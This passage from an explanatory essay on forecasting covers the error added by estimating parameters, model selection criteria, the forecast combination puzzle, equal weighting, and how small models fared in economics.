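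3. In the forecast, each coefficient's error gets multiplied by a new value of its predictor, which has a variance of 1. The new values are independent of one another, so the k contributions simply add up to k × s²/(T − k − 1).

Adding the noise gives the whole expected error:

out-of-sample error = s² × (1 + k/(T − k − 1))

The formula is exact when T is at least k + 2. Belkin, Hsu and Xu credit it to Breiman and Freedman's *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (1983) and prove a more general version in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019).

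Increasing k has the opposite effect on the data used for fitting. With k coefficients, least squares fits a share k/T of the noise in the sample, so the average squared error on that data is s² × (1 − k/T). This error falls steadily as the forecaster adds predictors and reaches zero when k equals T.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, separate two reasons for the gap between fit and forecast. Imagine first that the past repeats itself with exactly the same predictor values but fresh noise. The noise that the model absorbed is now a source of error, and the expected error is s² × (1 + k/T). Real forecasts also involve new predictor values, sometimes in combinations that the sample barely covered, and this raises the error further. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the figures are:

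| Coefficients | Past data | Fresh noise, same predictor values | New data altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.21 |

Estimating five coefficients adds about 5 percent to the unavoidable error, estimating fifty adds 102 percent, and estimating eighty adds 421 percent. The added error grows faster than the number of coefficients because each new coefficient has its own estimation error and also makes the others harder to estimate. Someone who judged these models by fit would prefer the one with eighty coefficients, which forecasts much worse than the other two.

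### A false model that wins until observation 123

Now suppose a forecaster can choose between two models of a series that depends on two strong predictors and twenty weak ones, with a noise variance of 1. Each weak predictor contributes 0.01 to the variance of the series, so together they contribute 0.2. The large, true model includes all 22 predictors, and the small, false model includes only the two strong ones.

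The omitted predictors are independent of the two in the small model, so their signal acts like additional noise. The small model therefore behaves like a correct model with a noise variance of 1.2:

small model: 1.2 × (1 + 2/(T − 3))

large model: 1 × (1 + 22/(T − 23))

| Observations | Small, past data | Large, past data | Small, new data | Large, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.13 | 0.39 | 1.27 | 2.69 |
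| 60 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 1.59 |
| 123 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 600 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

At 60 observations, the small model's error of 1.24 consists of 1 for noise, 0.2 for squared bias and 0.04 for variance. The large model has no bias, but its variance is 0.59. The two models have equal error at 123 observations, and by 600 the large one is clearly more accurate. With more data, the large model's error keeps falling towards 1, but the small model's can't fall below 1.2 because it still leaves out part of the signal.

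The small model is false however much data there is, but it forecasts better only when there are fewer than 123 observations. Collecting 123 monthly observations takes more than ten years. No series in M1 or M3 had more than 132 observations, so a forecaster fitting a model to one of those series alone would rarely have had enough data for twenty predictors this weak.

A compromise, such as including ten of the weak predictors, doesn't help in this example because the weak predictors are all equally strong. Each one added makes the forecast worse when there are fewer than 123 observations and better when there are more. At exactly 123, the error is 1.22 however many the model includes.

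If some predictors are stronger than others and the forecaster knows their order, the best model usually includes some of them but not all. Belkin and colleagues consider 100 predictors and 40 observations. The second predictor has a quarter of the first's signal, the third has a ninth, and so on. When the noise variance is a twenty-fifth of the total signal, their formula gives the lowest error when the model uses the first 14 predictors. When the noise is as large as the signal, which is closer to what economists face, the best number drops to four. Breiman and Freedman concluded more generally that the best number of predictors is a small fraction of the number of observations.

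### When is a weak predictor worth including?

The same formula gives a rule for a single predictor. Suppose a model already has k predictors, and the forecaster is considering another that would contribute b² to the variance of the series. Since 1 + k/(T − k − 1) equals (T − 1)/(T − k − 1), the two expected errors are

without it: (s² + b²) × (T − 1)/(T − k − 1)

with it: s² × (T − 1)/(T − k − 2)

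Setting the second below the first and simplifying leaves

b² > s²/(T − k − 2)

For a model with few predictors relative to its data, this is roughly b² > s²/T, so a predictor is worth including only if its signal exceeds the noise variance divided by the number of observations. Each weak predictor in the example has a signal of 0.01, so this rule puts the crossover at 100 observations instead of 123. The rule also explains Kolassa's result, because the seasonal pattern had a variance of about 30, which is less than the noise variance divided by twelve months, 75.

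*Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2018) reaches almost the same boundary for a regression with a constant and two predictors that may be correlated. Correlation matters because b² counts only the part of a predictor's signal that the other predictors don't already carry. If a weak predictor has a correlation of 0.9 with a strong one, only 19 percent of its signal is independent of the strong one, and the forecaster needs about five times as many observations as with uncorrelated predictors before including it improves the forecast. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) lists much the same conditions under which a regression with too few predictors forecasts better than the true one: noisy data, small coefficients on the omitted predictors, high correlation among predictors, and a small sample.

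The rule applies whether or not the predictor truly affects the series. A scientist who wants to know what drives sales has good reason to keep a real but weak cause in the model, even though it can make the forecast worse.

### How the Akaike criterion charges for parameters

Forecasters can't apply this rule directly, because b² and s² are unknown. Instead, they usually use a criterion that starts from the fit and adds a penalty for each parameter. Hirotugu Akaike proposed the best-known one in 1973.

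The size of the penalty follows from the expected errors above. On the past data, a correct model has an average squared error of s² × (1 − k/T). With fresh noise at the same predictor values, the figure is s² × (1 + k/T). The fit is therefore too flattering by 2s²k/T, and adding that amount back removes the flattery. When s² is known, the Akaike criterion ranks models by

average squared error on the past data + 2s²k/T

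and the forecaster picks the model with the lowest score. When s² is unknown, a common form is T × log(average squared error) + 2k, which also has a penalty of 2 for each coefficient.

In the example with 60 observations, the small model scores 1.16 + 0.07 = 1.23 on average and the large model 0.63 + 0.73 = 1.37. Lower scores are better, so the criterion correctly favours the small model, although the large one fits the past nearly twice as well.

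The Akaike penalty is 2, even though a predictor is worth including as soon as T × b²/s² exceeds about 1, because the forecaster sees only the estimated coefficient. Estimation error inflates the square of the estimate, which adds 1 to this ratio on average, so a predictor exactly on the boundary has an estimated ratio of 2 on average. Castle and colleagues show that the Akaike penalty amounts to a significance test at the 16 percent level, considerably looser than the conventional 5 percent. A forecaster should therefore sometimes keep a predictor that a conventional test would reject.

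The penalty is too small for a model with many parameters relative to its data, because it accounts for new noise but not for new predictor values. With 50 coefficients and 100 observations, the penalty is 1.0 times the noise variance, while the actual gap between fitting error and forecast error is 1.52 times. In the example with twenty weak predictors, the criterion switches to the large model at about 102 observations instead of 123. Switching early reduces accuracy by at most about 4 percent.

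Rosset and Tibshirani add the missing part of the penalty. When the forecaster also has to estimate s², their corrected score is

(sum of squared errors on the past data) × (T − 1) / ((T − k)(T − k − 1))

This is the same as an older criterion, Sₚ, which Breiman and Freedman found to be the best rule for choosing how many predictors to use when there are very many. In the example with 60 observations, its scores average 1.24 and 1.59, exactly the true errors, but any single score can be far off. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that when there are half as many coefficients as observations, having to estimate s² makes the variance of the score about 16 times larger.

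### The cost of searching

All of these formulas assume that the forecaster chose the predictors before looking at the data. Most forecasters instead try many combinations, keep the one that looks best and count its coefficients. This count leaves out the errors that come from the search, which forecasters call selection error. Newbold found an example in 1974, when a few outliers led modellers to the wrong ARIMA structure.

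Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, considers a case in which every predictor is useless. Suppose there are 20 predictors, uncorrelated with one another in the sample, and the forecaster keeps those that pass the Akaike test. Each has a 16 percent chance of passing, so about three pass on average. If the forecaster had picked three at random before seeing the data, they would have added about 3s² of estimation error in total over the sample. But the test keeps the predictors whose estimates are furthest from their true value of zero. Breiman's result implies a total estimation error of 11.6s², between three and four times what the number of predictors kept would suggest.

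That is still better than fitting all 20 predictors, which would give an error of 20s². More seriously, the forecaster gets no warning. In Breiman's calculation, the criterion's estimate of the selected model's error is negative on average, which is impossible for a sum of squares. Breiman called it a "quiet scandal" that statisticians search for a model and then report standard statistics for it.

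Breiman also ran simulations with 40 candidate predictors, removing one at a time and using Mallows's Cp, a close relative of the Akaike criterion, to decide where to stop. In one set of runs, only three predictors mattered. With 60 observations, the chosen model's estimation error per observation was 0.38 times the noise variance, compared with 0.07 for the best model in the sequence. The full model's error would be 0.67 times the noise variance. With 600 observations, the search still kept too many predictors, nine on average, but the estimation error fell to 0.04, so the extra predictors did little harm.

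Breiman's remedy, the little bootstrap, measures how much a search overfits. The forecaster adds artificial noise to the outcomes, repeats the whole search and checks how closely the new model follows that noise. With 60 observations, this cut the error from 0.38 to 0.16. It was no better than Cp when 21 weak, correlated predictors mattered, because either method could easily drop a predictor that belonged in the model.

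*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) expresses the extra overfitting from searching for predictors as a number of parameters. The measure adds up how strongly each fitted value follows its own observation. For a regression on a fixed list of predictors, the total equals the number of coefficients. In a simulation with 20 observations, Tibshirani searched for the best subset of ten candidate predictors. When the selected model had slightly fewer than three coefficients on average, it followed the data as closely as a regression with about nine. With 100 useless predictors, searching can add the equivalent of nearly 50 parameters to those that remain in the model.

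In the M5 competition, 257 teams lost to exponential smoothing even though another of their submissions would have beaten it. Selection error probably also hurt many of these teams. Using exponential smoothing without considering alternatives avoids selection error, so almost all the error that fitting adds comes from estimating the method's two parameters.

### The "bias bias"

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) argue in *The bias bias* that researchers worry far too much about bias and too little about variance. Symptoms of this habit, which they call the "bias bias", include judging models by fit, testing only one model, and assuming that more information and computation always improve a prediction. They also think it is a mistake to measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters alone, and they use an experiment to show why.

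The task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no facts about each city, such as whether it has a university, an airport or a top-division football team. A rule called take-the-best ranks the facts by how often each one points to the larger city in a sample. For a new pair of cities, it decides using only the highest-ranked fact on which they differ. A "greedy" version of the rule chooses the top fact in the same way, but after each choice it ranks the remaining facts again using only the pairs still undecided.

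The two versions have the same form and number of parameters, and the greedy one provably fits the sample better. For each of many sample sizes, Brighton and Gigerenzer drew 5,000 random samples from the 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and tested the rules on the remaining cities. Take-the-best was more accurate than the greedy version at nearly every sample size. It also beat logistic regression, a neural network and several other standard methods.

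The greedy version ranks later facts from fewer and fewer pairs, so its rankings change more from one sample to the next. This gives it higher variance even though it has the same number of parameters. Estimation error therefore depends on how much data is used for each estimate as well as on the number of parameters.

Take-the-best was less accurate than the greedy version in an artificial set of objects where each fact mattered half as much as the one before, and again the difference came from variance. The cities experiment also tests predictions about unseen cities rather than future events. It is good evidence that variance can decide which method is more accurate, but it gives little reason to expect any particular simple rule to forecast well.

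### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the out-of-sample error assumes that the coefficients, the noise variance and the distribution of the predictors are the same in the forecast period as in the sample. If any of these changes, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its number of parameters.

The exact formula also requires independent observations, which economic and business series rarely provide. One month's figure usually resembles the last, and the predictors in an ARIMA model are themselves past values and past errors. For many such models, s² × (1 + k/T) is still a reasonable approximation in long samples. When both the predictors and the noise persist from month to month, 120 observations typically contain less information than 120 independent ones, so more data is needed before a weak predictor is worth including.

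The assumption of normally distributed predictors matters less, as long as extreme values are rare. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 50 predictors and 100 observations, and found the formula very accurate both for normal predictors and for predictors spread evenly over a range. When predictors occasionally took extreme values, the formula considerably underestimated the variance, which makes large models look safer than they are.

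Finally, the derivation assumes least squares with no shrinkage, so each predictor is either left out or included at its full estimated weight. Shrinking the weak coefficients towards zero would reduce their variance but add some bias, and could make all twenty weak predictors useful well before observation 123. The formula also stops applying once there are nearly as many coefficients as observations. The expected error is infinite when k reaches T − 1, but Belkin and colleagues show that it can fall again beyond T if the forecaster chooses the smallest coefficients that fit the data. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) analyses this pattern for another type of regression.

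## Why is a simple average of forecasts so hard to improve on?

A combination is a weighted or equal average of several forecasts. Combinations have done well since M1 because the errors of different methods partly cancel. Weights estimated from past errors often produce worse forecasts than equal weights, even though some methods are more accurate than others and estimated weights could favor them. Economists have called this the forecast combination puzzle since Stock and Watson (2004) encountered it in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*.

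A simple average is hard to improve on mainly because other weights have to be estimated, and errors in those estimates make the combined forecast less accurate. This explanation works only if the best possible weights are not much better than equal ones.

### The best weight for two forecasts

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. Suppose forecasts A and B are both right on average, their errors have variances v_A and v_B, and the covariance of the errors is c. A combination that gives A the weight w and B the weight 1 − w has an error variance of

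w²v_A + (1 − w)²v_B + 2w(1 − w)c

which is lowest when

w = (v_B − c) / (v_A + v_B − 2c)

Suppose forecast A has an error variance of 1, forecast B has an error variance of 1.2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The covariance is then 0.8 × √1.2 = 0.876, and the best weight for A is 0.324/0.447, or 0.72. This weight gives an error variance of 0.966, against 0.988 for equal weights and 1 for A alone. Even knowing the best weight would therefore reduce the error variance by only 2.3 percent relative to equal weights.

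The gain is small because A and B tend to be close together. A wrong weight increases the mean squared error by the square of the mistake in the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, which is 0.447 here. Equal weights are off by 0.22, so they add 0.22² × 0.447, or about 0.022.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past forecasts. Rearranging the combined error gives

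B's error = w × (A − B) + combined error

This is a regression with one coefficient and no constant. The forecaster regresses B's past errors on the past gaps between the forecasts, and the slope is the estimated weight. With T past forecasts and normally distributed errors, estimating one coefficient raises the expected squared error to

0.966 × (1 + 1/(T − 2))

| Past forecasts | Estimated weight | Equal weights |
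|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.019 | 0.988 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| 45 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| 120 | 0.974 | 0.988 |

Error in estimating the weight cancels the whole gain unless about 45 past forecasts are available, which takes more than eleven years for a quarterly forecast. With 45, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.22, as large as the gap between 0.72 and one half. With fewer than 30, using A alone would be better than estimating the weight.

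The econometrician Graham Elliott points out that Bates and Granger themselves noticed that simple averages did well, which led them to consider simpler weights. One of their proposals ignores the correlation and weights each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the example, A gets a weight of 1.2/2.2, or 0.55, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.980. This method loses nearly two thirds of the possible gain, but the estimated weight varies only about a fifth as much from sample to sample. It should beat equal weights with as few as ten past forecasts, while the full Bates-Granger weight needs nearly 70 to do better than this simpler one.

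*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes extensive tests by Newbold and Granger in 1974 and by Winkler and Makridakis in 1983. In both, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to use them.

### More forecasts, more weights

With N forecasts, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

where Σ is the table of error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. The weights add up to one, so the forecaster has to estimate N − 1 of them. The regression now explains one forecast's errors by its gaps from each of the others, and estimation raises the expected squared error by a share of (N − 1)/(T − N). With ten forecasts and 40 quarters of past errors, that is 9/30, or 30 percent. Equal weights therefore win unless their error variance is more than 30 percent above the best possible.

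No other weighting improves on a simple average whenever every row of Σ has the same total. This happens, for example, when all the forecasts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation.

### What did the studies find?

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed the research since the 1960s, in which simple averages had often beaten more refined combinations. Clemen listed the reason as an open question. The studies differed considerably in their data and methods, so the review shows that the pattern is common but not what causes it.

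Stock and Watson forecast output growth in seven countries, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they were less accurate than those from a model that used only past growth. Combinations of these forecasts often beat that model. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, depended least on each forecast's recent performance.

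Stock and Watson found the simple average's success hard to explain if the economy is stable. Instability would help explain it, because a regression on past errors estimates the average of the weights that were best in the past, and these may no longer be best.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argued that error in estimating the weights is enough to explain why a simple average is hard to improve on. They supported this with a small simulation and a second look at an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They concluded that the simple average's advantage in that study was too small to matter in practice. Their explanation applies best when the ideal weights are close to equal, since estimating them then adds error and has almost no benefit.

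Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, used a similar simulation to measure how much accuracy is lost by estimating the weight. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two, then combined a forecast from the latest value with a forecast from the value before it. Both forecasts used their true coefficients, so only the weight had to be estimated, from 30 observations. They ran the experiment a million times for each type of series. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated Bates-Granger weight raised the error variance by 3 to 4 percent compared with equal weights, about the increase expected from estimating one coefficient with so little data. The weight that ignores correlation raised it by about 1 percent at most.

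They also point out that estimated weights can bias a combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased, because the weights and the forecasts may come from the same data. In their simulation this bias was negligible, so nearly all the loss of accuracy came from variance.

### How much could better weights gain?

Estimation error would rarely cancel the gain from using ideal weights instead of equal ones if that gain were large, so Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, asked how large it can be. They split each forecaster's error into a shock that nobody could have predicted and a private mistake. All forecasters share the shock, which makes their errors similar. If the shock and the private mistakes have the same variance, two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 even when their private mistakes are unrelated.

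Elliott and Liao examined forecasts of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, covering late 1968 to 2019. They formed every group of three forecasters who had all forecast more than 40 of the same quarters, 6,648 groups in all. Estimated weights necessarily fit the past better than a simple average, but out of sample the simple average did better in about half the groups. The forecasters were similar in accuracy, and the private mistakes of every pair were positively correlated.

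They then simulated groups with these properties, adding the condition that none of the best weights is negative. The possible gain was usually below 5 percent. With seven forecasters, 100 past forecasts, and a variance of 1 for both the shock and the private mistakes, the average squared errors were:

| Weights | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.404 |
| Estimated | 1.495 |
| Equal | 1.427 |

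The condition on negative weights is crucial. When Elliott and Liao dropped it, estimated weights had a lower error (1.398) than equal weights (1.469). Claeskens and colleagues show that, for two forecasts, a negative weight is best when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. In the example of A and B, that ratio is 0.91, so at any higher correlation the forecaster should move A's forecast away from B's. Estimation error is therefore a good explanation of the puzzle when forecasters have similar skill, but it does not guarantee that equal weights will be more accurate.

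### Is estimation error the whole explanation?

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier and colleagues (2023) blame the tests researchers use to compare combinations. When two combinations contain the same forecasts and differ only in their weights, variability in the underlying models can easily hide a large difference between the weights. In that case, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that equal weights are just as good.

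The problem is serious even in the simple example of A and B. If the errors are normal and independent, a forecaster who knew the best weight would need about 700 test forecasts, or nearly 60 years of monthly forecasts, before that weight's advantage over equal weights reached two standard errors. This objection helps to explain why researchers so rarely find a clear winner, but not why estimated weights should do worse on average in small samples, as they did in the simulations by Claeskens and colleagues.

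Qian and colleagues, in *On the forecast combination puzzle*, add that forecasters combine forecasts for different reasons. Some want to do about as well as the best single forecast without knowing which one it is, while others hope to beat all of them. Using a combination method without considering which situation applies can make a simple average look better.

If estimation error is the main cause, estimated weights should beat a simple average once there is enough data for each weight. Two recent studies fit this prediction. One of them, *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), combined forecasts of patients' measurements in five intensive-care databases, fitting separate weights for each variable. The fitted weights improved on the best single model by 8.67 percent, though the best fixed rule achieved most of that gain, 7.89 percent, without fitting any weights. The study attributes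 the fitted weights' advantage over the fixed rule to the large number of observations per weight.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, combined 119 forecasts for each of five American economic series, using a different predictor for each forecast. They started from the simple average and added individual forecasts' deviations from it, using methods that drop or reduce the less useful ones. They report significant gains over the average in a ten-year test. But they had 480 months of data for estimating the weights, and few forecasters have forty years of past forecasts for the same quantity.

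### When unequal weights pay

Unequal weights help most when one forecast is much worse than another. In one simulation by Claeskens and colleagues, one forecast had more than twice the error variance of the other. Estimated weights reduced the combined forecast's error variance by about 15 percent compared with equal weights, even with only 30 observations. But they did only slightly better than the more accurate forecast alone, so dropping the worse forecast would have given almost the same benefit.

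Equal weights also do badly when many of the forecasts are near copies of one another. Elliott and Liao simulated eight forecasters, two with unrelated private mistakes and six who made almost the same mistakes as each other. The best combination was a simple average of the first two that ignored the other six. With 100 past forecasts, the squared error was 1.735 for equal weights on all eight and 1.614 for estimated weights. Using a simple average of whichever group had the most accurate average in the past reduced it to 1.530, close to the ideal 1.5. Elliott and Liao show that this kind of case is the least favourable to a simple average of everyone, provided that the forecasters are equally accurate and that no correlations or best weights are negative.

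A forecaster can also get more data for the weights by learning them from many series. Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues did this for the combination that came second in M4. They computed 42 statistical features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and trained a gradient-boosted model on the M4 series to set the weights for each new forecast from these features. By Wang and colleagues' count, the combination contained nine forecasting models, each fitted to one series at a time. One short series has too few past errors to estimate eight independent weights well, but M4 had 100,000 series. Simple averages were still competitive in M4, and one with equal weights came third on the yearly data.

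### Equal weights in a regression

The coefficients in a regression are also weights, and a forecaster can make them equal. The forecaster puts all the predictors on the same scale, reverses those that should lower the outcome, and adds them up. Only the size of the total effect then has to be estimated. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes made the case for such models in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, using examples that included predictions of graduate students' grades. In these examples, equal weights predicted better than expert judges and often about as well as regression did on new cases.

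Suppose ten independent predictors have true coefficients spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, and the noise variance is 1. Equal weights treat all ten coefficients as 0.2. This misses a signal with a variance of only 0.041, although the strongest predictor matters three times as much as the weakest. With 40 observations, the expected squared errors are

equal weights: 1.041 × (1 + 1/38) = 1.07

regression: 1 × (1 + 10/29) = 1.34

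The regression needs about 230 observations to match equal weights. But equal weights depend on knowing the direction of each effect. If half of the predictors had the wrong sign, much of the signal would cancel out.

Andreas Graefe applied the idea to American presidential elections. He made the forecast from 27 equally weighted variables that Green and Armstrong's review describes. Equal weights let him use all 27, because far too few elections have good data to estimate a coefficient for each.

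### Dividing money equally

Investors face a similar choice when they divide money among assets. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. An investor who only wants the lowest variance can use the same formula as for N forecasts, with returns in place of forecast errors. The full method also requires estimating each asset's expected return, which is much harder to get right.

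*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compares optimised portfolios with an equal division of the money. A 2006 draft of the paper, *1/N*, gives an extreme example. Two assets each have an expected return of 8 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first return at 9 percent instead of 8, the formula produces a portfolio with 635 percent of the money in the first asset and a 535 percent bet against the second.

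The draft compares 14 portfolio models on seven sets of monthly returns, with each model estimated from the previous 60 or 120 months. None of the models was consistently better than equal division. One measure of performance was the monthly Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. On a set of American industry sectors, the basic optimised portfolio had a ratio of 0.38 on the data used to fit it but only 0.08 out of sample, compared with 0.19 for equal division. The best of the 14 models did not use expected returns and restricted bets against assets, but their lead over equal division was rarely statistically significant.

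DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data optimisation would need. If the investor knows the variances and covariances and only has to estimate the expected returns of N assets from M months, optimisation pays when

S² − E² > N/M

where S is the true monthly Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and E is that of equal division. For the American stock market they set S at 0.15 and E at 0.12, so the left side is 0.0081, and 25 assets require about 3,100 months. Their published figures, which also allow for errors in the covariances, are around 3,000 months for 25 assets and about 6,000 for 50. That is 250 and 500 years of data.

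These figures are very sensitive to the Sharpe ratios. With S at 0.40 and E at 0.20, the requirement for 25 assets drops to just over 200 months. But the 0.40 comes from portfolios fitted to past returns, which makes optimisation look better than it is.

*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, by Yuan and Zhou, lists many methods that later researchers have proposed to reduce the estimation error. Gelmini (2024) repeated the original study and found that changing the length of the estimation period or the time between trades was not enough to beat equal division systematically. In the 2006 draft, several optimised portfolios earned higher risk-adjusted returns than equal division on one dataset, which contained only three assets, but the differences were not significant.

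## How have small models fared in economics and finance?

Economic forecasters have little data to learn from. Quarterly national accounts for the United States begin in 1947, which gives just over 300 observations, and data on floating exchange rates begin only in 1973. But there are hundreds of possible predictors. Most of them are only weakly related to future outcomes, especially in financial markets, where investors trade on any reliable pattern until it disappears.

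A vector autoregression predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them, so the number of coefficients grows quickly. With p series and L lags, it has p²L coefficients, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) points out. Twenty series with four quarterly lags need 1,600 coefficients, or 80 per equation. With 200 quarters of data and independent predictors, estimating 80 coefficients by least squares would raise the expected squared error 67 percent above the unavoidable noise. Shrinkage can reduce that increase considerably.

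A large model can fail in these conditions because its predictors carry little information about the future, or because they carry some but estimation error outweighs it. Researchers can't distinguish these problems just by comparing the model with a small one, because both lead to the same poor score. They can do so by keeping the predictors but getting the coefficients another way, such as from theory. If the forecasts are still bad, estimation error was not the main problem.

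### Large macroeconomic models

In the 1960s economists began to forecast with large systems of equations for the whole economy. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, compared one built by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania with small ARIMA models. Each ARIMA model used only past values of the series it forecast. The large model fitted the earlier data better, but the ARIMA models forecast later values of most variables more accurately.

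Other economists ran similar tests. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, compared the quarterly models then available. Narasimham, Castellino and Singpurwalla, in *On the Predictive Performance of the BEA Quarterly Econometric Model*, compared a government model of national output with a small ARIMA model. These studies helped make ARIMA models popular in the 1970s, but ARIMA models lost to even simpler methods in Makridakis and Hibon's 1979 comparison.

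Nelson's result is good evidence that a large model can fit well and forecast badly, but it doesn't show why. The large model had many estimated coefficients, but its equations may also have been poor at describing how slowly economic series move, which is the main strength of ARIMA models.

### Exchange rates

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, asked whether economic theory could forecast exchange rates better than assuming no change. They used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the mark, the yen and the pound, and for an average of the dollar's value against several currencies. They made their first forecasts with models fitted to only 45 months of data, then added one month at a time, re-estimating every model and forecasting one, three, six and twelve months ahead.

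Meese and Rogoff tested three economic models. The first explains the exchange rate by differences between two countries in money supply, income and short-term interest rates. The second allows for prices that adjust slowly and adds expected inflation, and the third also includes trade balances. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of these predictors, which a real forecaster would not have had. Even so, in the main comparison, none of the three had a lower root mean squared error than the no-change forecast for any currency or horizon, and neither did a vector autoregression or a long autoregression.

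Meese and Rogoff also tried versions with price levels in place of money supplies. The table shows their root mean squared errors twelve months ahead, roughly in percent.

| Exchange rate | No change | First model | With slow prices | With trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
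| Average dollar | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The economic models' errors are 9 to 48 percent larger than those of the no-change forecast, which is not very accurate either. In this version, the first model uses only price levels as predictors, so it has few coefficients to estimate, but its errors are still 17 to 26 percent larger than the no-change forecast's. Having too many parameters is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

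Some variations beat the no-change forecast, but not consistently. One version of the model with trade balances was 2 percent better for the average dollar at twelve months. Adding a single estimated parameter, the average monthly change, improved the pound forecasts by about half a percent at six and twelve months but made the yen forecasts much worse. Combining all seven forecasts with estimated weights never helped at one month. Some pairs of forecasts beat the no-change forecast, but none did so for more than one exchange rate.

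With so little data, estimation error could still have been the cause. Meese and Rogoff tested this in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983). They took the slopes from theory and earlier research on money demand instead of estimating them. The coefficient on relative money supplies was always 1, for instance, and the one for income ranged from 0.5 to 1 in size. They also tried six values for how long the model's errors persist. This gave 1,140 combinations across the three models, with only the intercept left to estimate.

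None of the combinations beat the no-change forecast for any of the three currencies at horizons under twelve months. If the models had been right and had failed only because of estimation error, some of these combinations should have worked. The study is therefore strong evidence that the models were wrong or that their relationships had changed. The predictors may still have some value, because the study tested only combinations that gave them a substantial effect. Forecasts with coefficients much closer to zero would have stayed near the no-change forecast and might have been slightly more accurate.

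At a horizon of 36 months, the best combinations had errors 30 to 50 percent below those of the no-change forecast. But Meese and Rogoff picked them after seeing the results, and the best one varied with the horizon, so they warned against reading much into the improvement.

More data should reduce estimation error, so later results provided another test. In 1985 Meese and Rogoff reported in *Was It Real?* that the dollar models were doing "somewhat less badly". But Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, found that the original result for horizons of one month to one year still held after 25 years. The exceptions are that some models beat a forecast of no change over horizons of more than two years, and that world commodity prices help to explain the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars.

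Rogoff also discusses an argument by Charles Engel and Kenneth West that a correct model might be of little use for forecasting. If today's exchange rate already reflects what traders expect of money supplies and interest rates far into the future, it will change mainly when there is news. This could explain why published data predict so little. But Rogoff points out that it can't explain why the models did badly even when they were given those variables' actual future values.

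### Inflation and last year's rate

Most economic models of inflation use some form of the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low and fall when it is high. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian compared forecasts from such models with a benchmark forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. This benchmark has no parameters to estimate.

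*Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (Stock and Watson, 2008) summarises Atkeson and Ohanian's results for 1984 to 1999. They tested 264 versions of the Phillips curve, with three measures of inflation, two measures of economic activity and various numbers of lags, against a benchmark that repeated last year's inflation rate. The versions' root mean squared errors ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times the benchmark's, so even the best was only about 1 percent more accurate. The Federal Reserve's own forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark.

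Later studies showed that the result depends on the period and the horizon. From 1977 to 1984, for example, Phillips curves forecast inflation better than repeating last year's rate did. Robert Gordon's "triangle" model, one of the larger versions, adds food, energy and import prices, and its 1990 form has 22 coefficients to estimate. In a test on 1977 to 1984, an earlier form had an error 20 percent lower than that of a small autoregression when forecasting two years ahead. Inflation swung widely in those years, and the extra predictors improved the forecasts by more than the errors in estimating their coefficients worsened them.

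### Why did inflation become harder to forecast?

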